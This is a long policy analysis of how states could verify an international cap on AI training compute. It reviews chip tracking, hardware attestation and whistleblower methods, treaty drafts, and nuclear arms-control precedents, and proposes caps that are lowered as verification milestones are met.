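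Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors will always leave a margin of error, and they think the method suits the earlier stages of an agreement, when a small share of undeclared computing matters little. If a cap falls every year, compute accounting would therefore become less useful just as the parties came to depend on it. A tight margin might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean manufacturing millions of them.

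Inspectors could avoid much of this development work by reading the code on every large cluster. Scher and Thiergart present this as a way to substitute access for technology. It needs no new hardware, but it shows a rival's experts a country's best training methods, so it is available now only in the technical sense.

### Sales records and location checks

Tracking new chips is mostly bookkeeping. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the plant, then check samples of the recorded chips until their owners destroy them. Scher and Thiergart think a register of owners and locations could be running in less than a year. The records would show how many chips each buyer received. They would contain little about chips sold before the register began, and a dishonest buyer could pass its chips on without updating the register.

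A location check depends less on the buyer's honesty. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because networks cause delays, but several servers together could locate the chip precisely enough to tell whether it is in Malaysia or China.

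The weakness is the secret key that each chip uses to sign its replies. If a state extracts the key, it can have another computer answer from the expected location while the chip is somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a leading state. They estimate two to four years for this kind of check. They also note that satellite positioning, an alternative, is easy to fake.

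A faster route might be to enclose each existing chip in a sealed box with a small, secure processor that handles the location check. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop the box and another to make and fit enough of them. But someone has to fit the boxes by hand, so this would only work for chips that inspectors had already found.

### Hardware that attests to its own use

More ambitiously, the chips themselves could record what they compute. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Inspectors could read the certificate instead of the code, and the state would reveal little else. In principle, inspectors could use this method to answer every question about a declared run, including its size.

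The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test a model without exposing it. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips will be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

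Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors can compare with the declared run. Both sides could examine the tap's design, and the operator could add it to existing clusters. However, the taps with access to the most data would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. The copied data is also useless if the operator encrypts it and keeps the key.

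The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, combines monitoring with the sealed box described earlier. Its processor could log what a chip does or stop it from working with other chips, and the box would destroy the chip if anyone broke in. The chips could also be made to require a regularly renewed licence, which would make a hidden cluster useless even if inspectors never found it. No other tool can do this, but FlexHEG would not affect older chips without the device. Each government would also worry that the other could use the licences to switch off its computers.

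Scher and Thiergart estimate that FlexHEG will take two to five years and rate its feasibility as medium. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed far more sharply about this general kind of hardware. The most optimistic expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible.

### Declarations and whistleblowers

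A state's declarations are useful mainly because they give inspectors specific claims to disprove. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer tells its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips confirms this before giving it access, much as banks already check their customers' identities. The board considers the system technically feasible, but a state that controls both the developer and the chip company can have them give the same false information.

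Inspectors can compare declarations with power bills, purchases of specialised equipment and company accounts. Baker and colleagues also recommend asking whether the declared activity makes sense for the organisation. An AI company that claimed to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations would deserve a closer look. These checks can expose a careless false declaration, but a government can forge the documents they rely on.

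Whistleblowers could help with all four tasks, because it is hard to coordinate many people to hide a violation. A training run at a leading company involves many people who could report one. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues want employees to be able to see, in confidence, what their employer has declared, and to meet inspectors regularly in person. If every employee attends these meetings, attending one does not identify anyone as an informer. Rewards and anonymous channels would encourage employees who have something to report.

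A small secret run would involve far fewer people, and the number will fall further as AI systems take over more of the engineering. This also limits interviews and espionage, although spies do not need the other state's permission.

### Why the main assessments disagree on readiness

The July 2025 assessment by Baker and colleagues, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews. It organises the tools into six layers, each a set of methods that could in theory cover all four tasks alone:

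- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, with analysis of the data they copy
- power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running samples
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

For each layer, Baker and colleagues outline a plausible defence against every form of evasion they thought of. But they expect that states could get around the first three layers until researchers solve the problems described above. Only the human layers are available at short notice, so the redundancy intended from having six layers does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues give no overall date for when the layers will be ready, because progress depends on funding, pilot projects and tests by skilled attackers.

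They also consider only computing by thousands of chips over several months, which is a narrower scope than a low compute cap would require. Three thousand H100-equivalents could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is 26 times the limit in MIRI's draft. They add that it may be more practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips, which corresponds to runs of roughly 10^27 FLOP or more.

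In the same month, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They conclude that states can verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, although some would need heavy investment in new equipment, and that technical and political barriers will limit agreements on other activities, above all detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. They add that research and policy decisions made soon could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

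They deliberately assume the worst in four respects:

- Developers can spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so a given amount of computing becomes much more powerful.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover that secret work in detail.

On these assumptions, they judge that states cannot verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. This rating is the most directly relevant of theirs because a compute cap is such a rule. Their proposed scheme relies mainly on simple monitoring devices in data centres and a jointly checked data centre that analyses the results without revealing secrets.

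Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. They consider many agreements verifiable even if governments need them very soon, although they also say that most of the methods they describe still require years of research. Both claims can be true because Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would give inspectors more access to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on keeping their secrets, which rules out most of that access. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what governments would allow, and the reluctance on both sides in 2026 makes Harack and colleagues' assumption the safer one.

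The estimated preparation time for one component can also mislead. Scher and Thiergart think compute accounting needs less than a year, but one of its inputs, re-running samples, may need five years. When they call a method highly feasible, they may mean only that engineers can install it, and they consider some methods with short preparation times easy to fool.

The assessments that agree on these points are less independent than they look. Scher co-wrote the Oxford assessment, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford assessment and Baker's. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager also took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN board's brief. The shared conclusions may well be right, but a small group of people has produced most of the evidence.

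### Prototypes and proposals in 2026

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is concerned that so few people work on technical verification of AI. In its 2026 recommendations on automated AI research, it counts barely 50 worldwide and calls even that figure optimistic. It considers none of the verification technology mature. If governments wanted a reliable agreement immediately, IFP thinks they would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

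Some of those people are now building equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the firm's pilot system, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

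Both firms have an interest in the success of verification technology, and Amodo's account gives no results from either project. Lucid's arrangement is more useful to a sceptical government because people whose job is to break the system decide how to test it. But racks in a cooperative research cluster are much easier to monitor than 100,000 chips in a data centre run by a state that wants to cheat. Amodo also says developers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind of claim. Nobody has yet settled whether the first product should measure the size of a training run.

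IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would set targets and deadlines. The consortium would supply shared hardware for experiments, because a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million. It would also offer prizes and build a complete data centre that outsiders could verify.

IFP's most interesting proposal is a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters. Teams would earn prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. Such a contest could measure how often violations are detected when people try to hide them, which none of the assessments has done. IFP also asks for programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose predecessor developed ways to detect nuclear tests. It wants intelligence agencies to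 improve their own tracking of foreign computing in case an agreement comes before the technology is ready.

### Export controls as a test of chip tracking

The United States already tries to keep its best AI chips from reaching China, so its export controls are a partial test of chip tracking. According to IFP, American and allied factories produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does, but the United States has only about ten times as much available to use as China. IFP, which favours tighter controls, attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, weak enforcement of rules on foreign chip factories, and the renting of chips abroad. Only part of the difference is a failure of tracking, because the US government approved some of the sales and allowed the renting.

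The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to follow chips after a sale. American authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the official chronology in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore's police checked Megaspeed's sites. In November 2026 the case was still open. Singapore said it had investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia had been sent on elsewhere, and Malaysia was looking into possible re-exports.

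No court has established what happened, but the delays matter either way. Seventeen months passed between the site checks and the November statements, enough time for five consecutive 100-day training runs. Nvidia's records could show what it had sold to Megaspeed, but investigators still had to find out where the equipment went next. Regular checks from the day of sale might have settled that question much sooner.

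Better tracking would not have prevented the political delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the sales. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government with evidence of a treaty violation could hesitate for the same reason.

Part of Megaspeed's business was providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, without moving chips to China. Even a perfect location check would have shown those chips where they were supposed to be. According to IFP, the White House has claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

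In the week of the Shenzhen meeting in November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this kind of remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements, because the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The rule took effect immediately, but it is too early to know how well it works. The rule depends on operators to find out and truthfully report who their customers are, and a customer can hide behind a front company.

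Congress has been slower, and location checks are not yet mandatory for American AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require them, but it had not passed when IFP urged Congress to adopt it. The Korea Times reported in November that the House had passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that the Senate was still considering proposals that included chip tracking by the Commerce Department.

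An agreed cap would give trackers some advantages that export officials lack. China would have accepted the checks, and its own inspectors would be tracking American chips. But a state that meant to cheat could still use front companies, false declarations and rented chips in countries outside the agreement. Inspectors would then have to monitor what chips compute, wherever they are, and find out who is using them.

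### The lowest cap each tool could support

None of these assessments states how low a cap each tool could support, so the table gives rough estimates based on the size of cluster each tool can deal with and the number of chips needed for a 100-day run at the cap. For sales records, the estimate uses the low end of MIRI's range for H100s smuggled into China, 100,000 chips, which could perform 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the number is nearer one million and one programme controls them all, the lowest cap that sales records could support would be about 10^28 FLOP. The figure for whistleblowers is a judgement based on the large staff that a run on 10,000 or more chips would probably need.

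Limits on the connections between chips might make a 10^25 cap checkable at known sites, but they don't address hidden chips. Because a determined state's hidden chips are hard to find, the lowest cap that outsiders could check with much confidence is somewhere near 10^27, unless a spy or whistleblower helps.

| Tool | What it can show now | Lowest cap it could support now (FLOP) | Preparation time estimated by Scher and Thiergart |
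|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Where large sites are | 10^26 if nobody hides the site; about 4 × 10^26 if a state does | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips at declared sites | How many chips a site holds | Any cap that the site has too few chips to reach | Under 1 year |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspected site holds a cluster | None without a lead to the site | No separate estimate |
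| Pods of 128 chips with slow outside links | That chips at a known site are not part of a large run | 10^25 | Under 1 year |
| Power patterns recorded during code access | Nothing reliable yet | None | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of a declared run | Nothing reliable between rivals yet | None | 1–5 years |
| Sales and production records | How many chips each buyer received | About 10^27, if at most 100,000 chips are missing | Under 1 year for a register |
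| Location checks | Nothing reliable against a state yet | None | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-resistant hardware that attests to its use | Nothing reliable against a state yet | None | 2–5 years |
| Declarations | What a state admits to having | None without other checks | Under 1 year for a register |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that a participant reveals | Perhaps 10^26 | Under 1 year |

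## Proposals that tie each cut to a verification milestone

Outsiders could probably check a cap of about 10^27 FLOP with today's tools. Negotiators who want lower caps could write them into the agreement and let each take effect once inspectors have shown they can check it. Such a reduction is a conditional cut, and the advance that inspectors must demonstrate is its verification milestone. The main treaty drafts come close to this idea in several places, but they do not make a lower cap depend on a stated advance in verification.

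### What makes a milestone usable

Both governments have to be able to observe a milestone. Washington might become more confident after recruiting a source in a Chinese ministry, but it could never show Beijing the evidence. The milestone also has to be relevant to the next cap. Counting chips at sites with 100,000 of them does little to show whether inspectors could find 116 chips, which are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

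Neither side should be able to block the milestone easily. Suppose the milestone were ten successful inspections of undeclared sites. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each such inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Once the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required only a majority of a 15-member council to approve an inspection.

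The agreement also has to name the body that certifies the result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a technical body whose staff represent some of the signatory states. MIRI's draft has one, the Coalition Technical Body, but the United States and China would each also run their own verification effort and receive everything the body collects. The two countries could interpret the same data differently, as American agencies did with Soviet nuclear tests, so the agreement would have to specify whose interpretation counts.

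Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the opposite problem of what condition should have to be met before the parties raise a cap. A good condition is accurate, meaning it captures whether the danger has fallen, and verifiable, meaning everyone can tell when the parties have met it. These two usually conflict, because progress in safety research is hard to establish beyond dispute. Finke also expects AI developers to work towards satisfying the condition whatever its purpose, while opponents of further development may try to keep it unmet. A conditional cut would reverse those interests, because developers who wanted to keep a high cap would gain if inspectors failed.

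For an agreement like MIRI's, Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by respect for national sovereignty, verifiability, and precedent. That order makes sense for raising a cap, because a dispute over the condition leaves the existing limit in force. In a conditional cut, the same dispute would leave the higher cap in force, so negotiators should give verifiability more weight and might accept a cruder milestone if it were harder to dispute.

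Finke's discussion of expert councils supports the same conclusion. If the signatories ask a council for an overall judgement of the risk from AI, they may reject the answer because they weigh the dangers differently. Finke proposes asking instead whether researchers have solved specific problems. Similarly, a certifier could more easily defend a report that inspectors found 28 of 30 test clusters than a judgement that verification was "adequate".

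### Effort and performance

An effort milestone counts what the parties have put into verification, such as inspectors hired or monitoring devices installed. A performance milestone measures what the verification system achieves, such as the share of chip production that inspectors can match to declarations or the share of planted violations they find.

Effort milestones are easier to agree on because both sides can count inspectors, and each knows in advance that it can do its part. But the parties could install thousands of devices and still be unable to check the next cap. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance, including on-chip compute meters and cryptographic proof that a training run complied.

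Koopmanschap and Barten come close to defining performance milestones when they describe what success would mean for each part of verification:

- no monitored facility violates the agreement
- all new chips that could contribute to a violation enter monitored facilities
- inspectors find all existing chips that could do so and bring them under monitoring

These are good descriptions of the goal, but nobody can observe that no hidden cluster remains. A milestone needs something measurable in its place.

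One possible milestone is the share of past chip production that inspectors can match to declared sites. Matching 99% would still leave about 200,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips unaccounted for. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, they could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 17 times a 10^26 cap. The milestone should therefore limit the number of missing chips, and that limit has to shrink with the cap. Matching is also weaker evidence if one government can forge both the production records and the site declarations.

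Having a separate team plant violations for inspectors to find would be a more direct test, if the team plants enough of them. Finding all of 14 hidden clusters would be good evidence that inspectors can detect more than 80% of them, because a system with an 80% detection rate would find all 14 only 4% of the time (0.8^14). But a system with a 95% detection rate would pass this test only about half the time.

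With thirty tests and two permitted misses, the 80% system would still pass only 4% of the time, but the 95% system would pass 81% of the time. Being fair to good inspectors therefore takes about twice as many tests. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so the team would have to vary its hiding places and methods.

Performance milestones are better evidence, but governments have several reasons to resist them. A state cannot promise in advance that inspectors will pass. A state that helps hide the test clusters can make them easy to find when it wants the next cut and hard to find when it doesn't. The rival could choose the hiding places instead, but that would give foreigners even more access. The host also learns from each miss what inspectors overlook, so the certifier might publish only the score and keep the details of the missed clusters from both governments. Both would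 then have to trust the certifier a great deal.

### MIRI's six stages

An appendix to MIRI's draft describes how governments might get from today's situation to the full agreement:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments begin tracking chips and researching verification.
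2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other in confidence where their data centres are, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the ban on large training runs, and they establish and test protocols for checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and on social problems such as unemployment.
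6. They apply the solutions and build superintelligence safely.

In the third stage, the parties test the checks before the ban applies, which is the idea behind a verification milestone. But Scher and colleagues do not say what result would count as a pass, who would judge it, or whether a poor result would delay the ban. No event in the sequence formally depends on the one before. There is also only one limit, so the parties would go from no cap to a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a single step.

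Scher and colleagues call the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They divide it into stages mainly so that governments can act while the political will for a full agreement is missing. In an earlier draft, they advised against smaller steps that would let AI development continue for now, arguing that the situation was already out of control and might not become much clearer before it was too late.

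As of late 2026, the United States and China have parts of the first two stages in place. They have agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents, but they do not notify each other of large training runs, and nobody is testing protocols for a shared limit.

### The calendar for registering clusters

A timetable in another appendix sets dates by which authorities should have found clusters of different sizes and begun to monitor them. It does not schedule cuts, since the cap would be 10^24 FLOP from the first day. The table compares each date with the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the cap, using Scher and colleagues' figures.

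| Clusters larger than | Registered by | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The registration deadlines closely match how quickly clusters could complete an illegal run, except for the largest clusters in each size band. A cluster of 100 chips that began an illegal run on the first day would not finish it before its deadline. But a cluster of 900 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, and it would not have to appear in the register until day 100.

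Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. On day 1, they would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. By day 10, they would be visiting sites with unusually high power use. By day 100, they would be accompanying trucks as owners moved clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into monitored buildings. Working down to clusters of 16 chips would take up most of the two-year timetable. This timetable conflicts with the agreement's text, which gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips.

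These steps are tied to dates rather than milestones, so the schedule would continue even if authorities had found only half the clusters above 1,000 chips by day 10. In the notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues consider a slower version that might "better track international verification capacity" as intelligence services improved. This version comes closest to a conditional cut, though it would stagger the duty to register clusters without changing the cap. They also note that more time would give states more chances to hide chips. That drawback applies to any gradual plan, and it suggests that the parties should register even small clusters at the start, while the cap is still high.

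The parties could sensibly agree to lower the cap only after the register covers the smaller clusters that would matter under the new limit. A cluster of 100 chips, for example, would need 117 days to reach a 10^24 cap but only 12 days to reach a 10^23 cap.

### What would change MIRI's cap, and who could stop it

MIRI's draft links changes in the cap to tests of what AI models can do. Its Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained within the limits. If models trained with the same amount of computation become much more capable, the body would have a reason to propose a lower cap. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models more dangerous.

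This trigger is reasonable for a government that fears the technology itself, but it doesn't depend on verification, so the technical body could propose a cap that inspectors couldn't check. The article also names no test score that would lower the cap, so the results would only "inform" the decision.

The United States and China can each veto any lasting change. The director-general can impose an emergency change for thirty days, but the council appoints the director-general and can end the appointment early. Other countries have no vote unless they join the council. The council must also hold a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working, but if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run at an unchanged cap would by the first conference be equivalent to one with 27 times the compute at the start.

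Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it makes a high cap equally hard to lower. MIRI's earlier version, the *Tentative Draft*, gave five council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries. The council would seek consensus on an emergency change for 24 hours and then decide by majority, so neither the United States nor China could have blocked a cut alone. However, a superpower that had lost a vote on its own AI industry might well have left the agreement.

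### Rules that already depend on verification

Parts of MIRI's draft have explicit verification triggers, but they impose restrictions when verification fails, whereas a conditional cut takes effect when verification improves. A factory must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track the chips leaving it, until the technical body declares that acceptable tracking is in place. Inspectors can refuse to permit a training run if the developer gives them too little access to its training data. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the draft also requires owners to switch chips off when nobody can establish what the chips are doing, and inspectors then check that they stay off.

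In each case, poor verification makes the restrictions tighter, so a chip manufacturer that wants to reopen has a strong reason to help inspectors succeed. With a conditional cut, poor verification leaves the looser limit in place, so a developer that wants to keep training large models has a reason to want inspectors to fail. The factory rule also leaves much to judgement, because the draft does not define "acceptable" tracking, and either superpower could veto the technical body's decision.

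### Two other treaty drafts

The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limits, because better algorithms would reduce the computation that a dangerous system needs. A new international agency could also adjust the limits, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and use human-level AI safely.

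This treaty does not use verification as a trigger. The parties would hold reviews on a schedule, could lower the cap because algorithms had improved, and could end the ban if there were evidence of safety. Governments would report their large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate an inspection procedure in good faith. The parties could therefore lower the cap before agreeing on any inspections.

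*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty whose condition is the danger of a model rather than progress in verification. A developer that uses more than a set amount of training computation must undergo audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes oversees the audits and can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The auditors verify that a company is acting safely, which is a different task from verifying that a rival state has no secret cluster.

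That treaty would depend on the quality of safety tests, which Scholefield and colleagues admit is poor. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's statement that today's tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start from a result that would clearly persuade policymakers and work backwards to a practical test. Verification milestones could use the same method. Before anyone designed a test, each government would state what result would make it accept the next cut.

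Scholefield and colleagues' review of other proposals shows the same pattern. The reason given for revising compute thresholds is that algorithms improve, and the suggested frequency ranges from once a year to every couple of months. One group of proposals would allow the riskiest development only after adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, which is again a milestone for safety research rather than for verification.

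### Proposals from 2026

It is hard to find a 2026 proposal that makes a lower cap depend on a stated verification result. One may exist, but the closest papers don't include such a rule. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements and listed no rule of this kind. This is weak evidence, because they left out papers on institutional design, where the rule would be most likely to appear.

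Finke surveyed eight treaties or groups of treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that stated the criteria for ending the treaty altogether. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Negotiators could likewise agree on the caps now and leave a technical body to write the tests for verification milestones. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would postpone the hardest argument, and a state that later disliked the tests could claim it had never accepted them.

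In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause frontier AI. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

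The exact number of months depends on the assumptions of one example, and Gan's pause has no conditional cuts. But the model includes the cost of running verification, which the other papers neglect. A milestone could require inspectors to reach a given detection rate at an affordable cost, because a system that is too expensive to keep running will not support a cap for long.

### An illustrative ladder from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP

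The following ladder is only an illustration of how conditional cuts might work. It treats a breach as significant if a violator could perform ten times the capped number of operations in 100 days, which takes about 116,000 H100-equivalents under a 10^26 cap and 116 under a 10^23 cap. A panel of seven experts certifies each milestone. Washington and Beijing each choose two members, and together they choose the other three from third countries. Certification takes five votes, so the two members chosen by either government cannot block it on their own.

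| Step | Cap (FLOP) | Milestone | Certifier | If inspectors fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | The register covers all known clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and at most 116,000 remain untraced worldwide | Panel, after auditing factory and sales records | The cap does not start, and factories that inspectors cannot track stop making AI chips |
| 2 | 10^25 | At most 11,600 H100-equivalents remain untraced, and inspectors in each country detect 28 of 30 undeclared training runs planted at declared sites | Panel, using results from a separate test team | The cap stays at 10^26, and owners switch off clusters that inspectors cannot check |
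| 3 | 10^24 | Inspectors in each country find 28 of 30 hidden test clusters of 1,160 chips within 100 days | Panel, using results from the test team | The cap falls to 3 × 10^24 if they find at least 24; otherwise it stays at 10^25 until a new test |
| 4 | 10^23 | Inspectors in each country find 28 of 30 hidden test clusters of 116 chips within 100 days | Panel, with the written consent of both governments | The cap stays at 10^24, and the parties review the plan within a year |

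The milestones change because no single measure works at every size. Record-keeping suits the higher caps, where inspectors can lose track of thousands of chips and still meet the standard. At 10^24 FLOP, they could miss only about 1,160 of 20.2 million chips, or one in 17,000, and ordinary clerical errors might exceed that. Planted clusters suit the lower caps better because large clusters are expensive. At $30,000 a chip, one cluster of 11,600 chips would cost about $350 million. For the same money, a test team could buy ten clusters of 1,160 chips and use each three times. Thirty clusters of 116 chips would cost about $100 million.

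Even the first milestone would be hard to meet. Around a million chips may be unaccounted for today, nearly nine times the number the milestone allows. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners, or house the chips at a monitored site with cheap electricity and let the owners keep using them remotely. These offers might bring in chips from owners with nothing to hide, but not from a state that was deliberately concealing them.

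The cuts would most likely stall between 10^25 and 10^24, where inspectors would have to find hidden clusters of about 1,000 chips. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said it was "sort of unclear" whether locating smaller data centres was feasible. Waiting may do little to reveal chips that a state hid before the agreement began, unless search methods improve.

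A pass would also be weaker evidence than it seems. A test team can rent a warehouse, but it cannot put a cluster inside a military base and staff it with people who fear prison if they talk, so inspectors would probably find fewer of a government's own clusters than of the team's. New methods could also make an old pass worthless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives decentralised training as an example of research that could endanger verification. The panel would have to repeat its tests after such an advance, and the agreement would have to specify whether a later failure raised the cap again.

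Requiring both governments to consent to the final cut gives each a veto, which a good milestone is supposed to avoid. The exception is there because a government might never sign the agreement if five experts could commit it to a cap that no known method can verify. A stricter design could drop the consent rule but might lose a signatory.

MIRI's more basic objection would be that the ladder starts at 10^26, 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft. If a developer trained a dangerous model under that first cap, later cuts would not remove it, and governments would have to control the model's use as well as the training of new models.

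The ladder also has to keep pace with improvements in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the three cuts from 10^26 to 10^23 would take a little over six years. If it grows sixfold each year, a cut is due every 15 months. Three rounds of 100-day tests take about ten months, so inspectors who failed once and had to repeat all three rounds would finish about five months after the cut was due.

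## Arms-control agreements that made steps depend on verification

Nobody has tried lowering compute caps in stages, but governments have several times delayed a step in an arms-control agreement until they had evidence that they could verify it. Nuclear testing is the closest parallel, because negotiators can lower a numerical limit on the size of explosions as detection improves.

| Case | Step that had to wait | Evidence required | Who judged it | Time taken | Outcome |
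|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1960 | Extending a ban to small underground tests | Research showing that instruments could detect them | The three governments negotiating | – | Talks stalled before the research began |
| Test-ban talks, 1962–63 | A ban on all tests | An agreed number of inspections a year | The same governments | – | A ban that left out underground tests |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | American ratification | Reliable measurement of Soviet tests | US presidents and the Senate | 16 years | In force in 1990 |
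| Complete test ban, 1996 | American ratification | Confidence in detecting very small tests | The US Senate | 3 years | Rejected in 1999 |
| General disarmament, 1961 | Each new stage of disarmament | Proof of the last stage and readiness to check the next | Never settled | – | No treaty |
| Iran, 2015 | A second round of sanctions relief | A finding that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, or eight years | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 8 years | The date came without the finding |
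| North Korea, 2008 | The next exchange of concessions | A protocol for checking its nuclear declaration | The six governments negotiating | About 6 months | Talks collapsed |

None of these limits was lowered because inspectors had met an agreed milestone. Verification did make it possible to ratify the 150-kiloton limit and, in Iran's case, to grant an earlier round of sanctions relief.

### Banning only what could be checked

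An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could tell the two apart. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. They left open who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide whether to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that detection was harder than the experts had thought.

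President Eisenhower proposed an immediate ban on the nuclear tests that the parties could already monitor. His proposal, set out in *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1960), covered tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and the nearer regions of space, along with underground tests large enough to detect. A joint research programme would then allow "a systematic extension of the ban" to smaller underground tests. The dividing line was a seismic magnitude of 4.75, according to an American briefing paper in an archive kept by the advocacy group ICAAD. A press question in the same archive equates this with 19 kilotons.

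The proposal would lower the threshold once better instruments made smaller tests detectable, but it set no detection rate that would trigger the change. Another official paper, published by the State Department, acknowledged that research alone could not settle the matter, because some explosions would still be too small to distinguish from earthquakes however good the instruments became. The paper called accepting that risk a "purely political decision".

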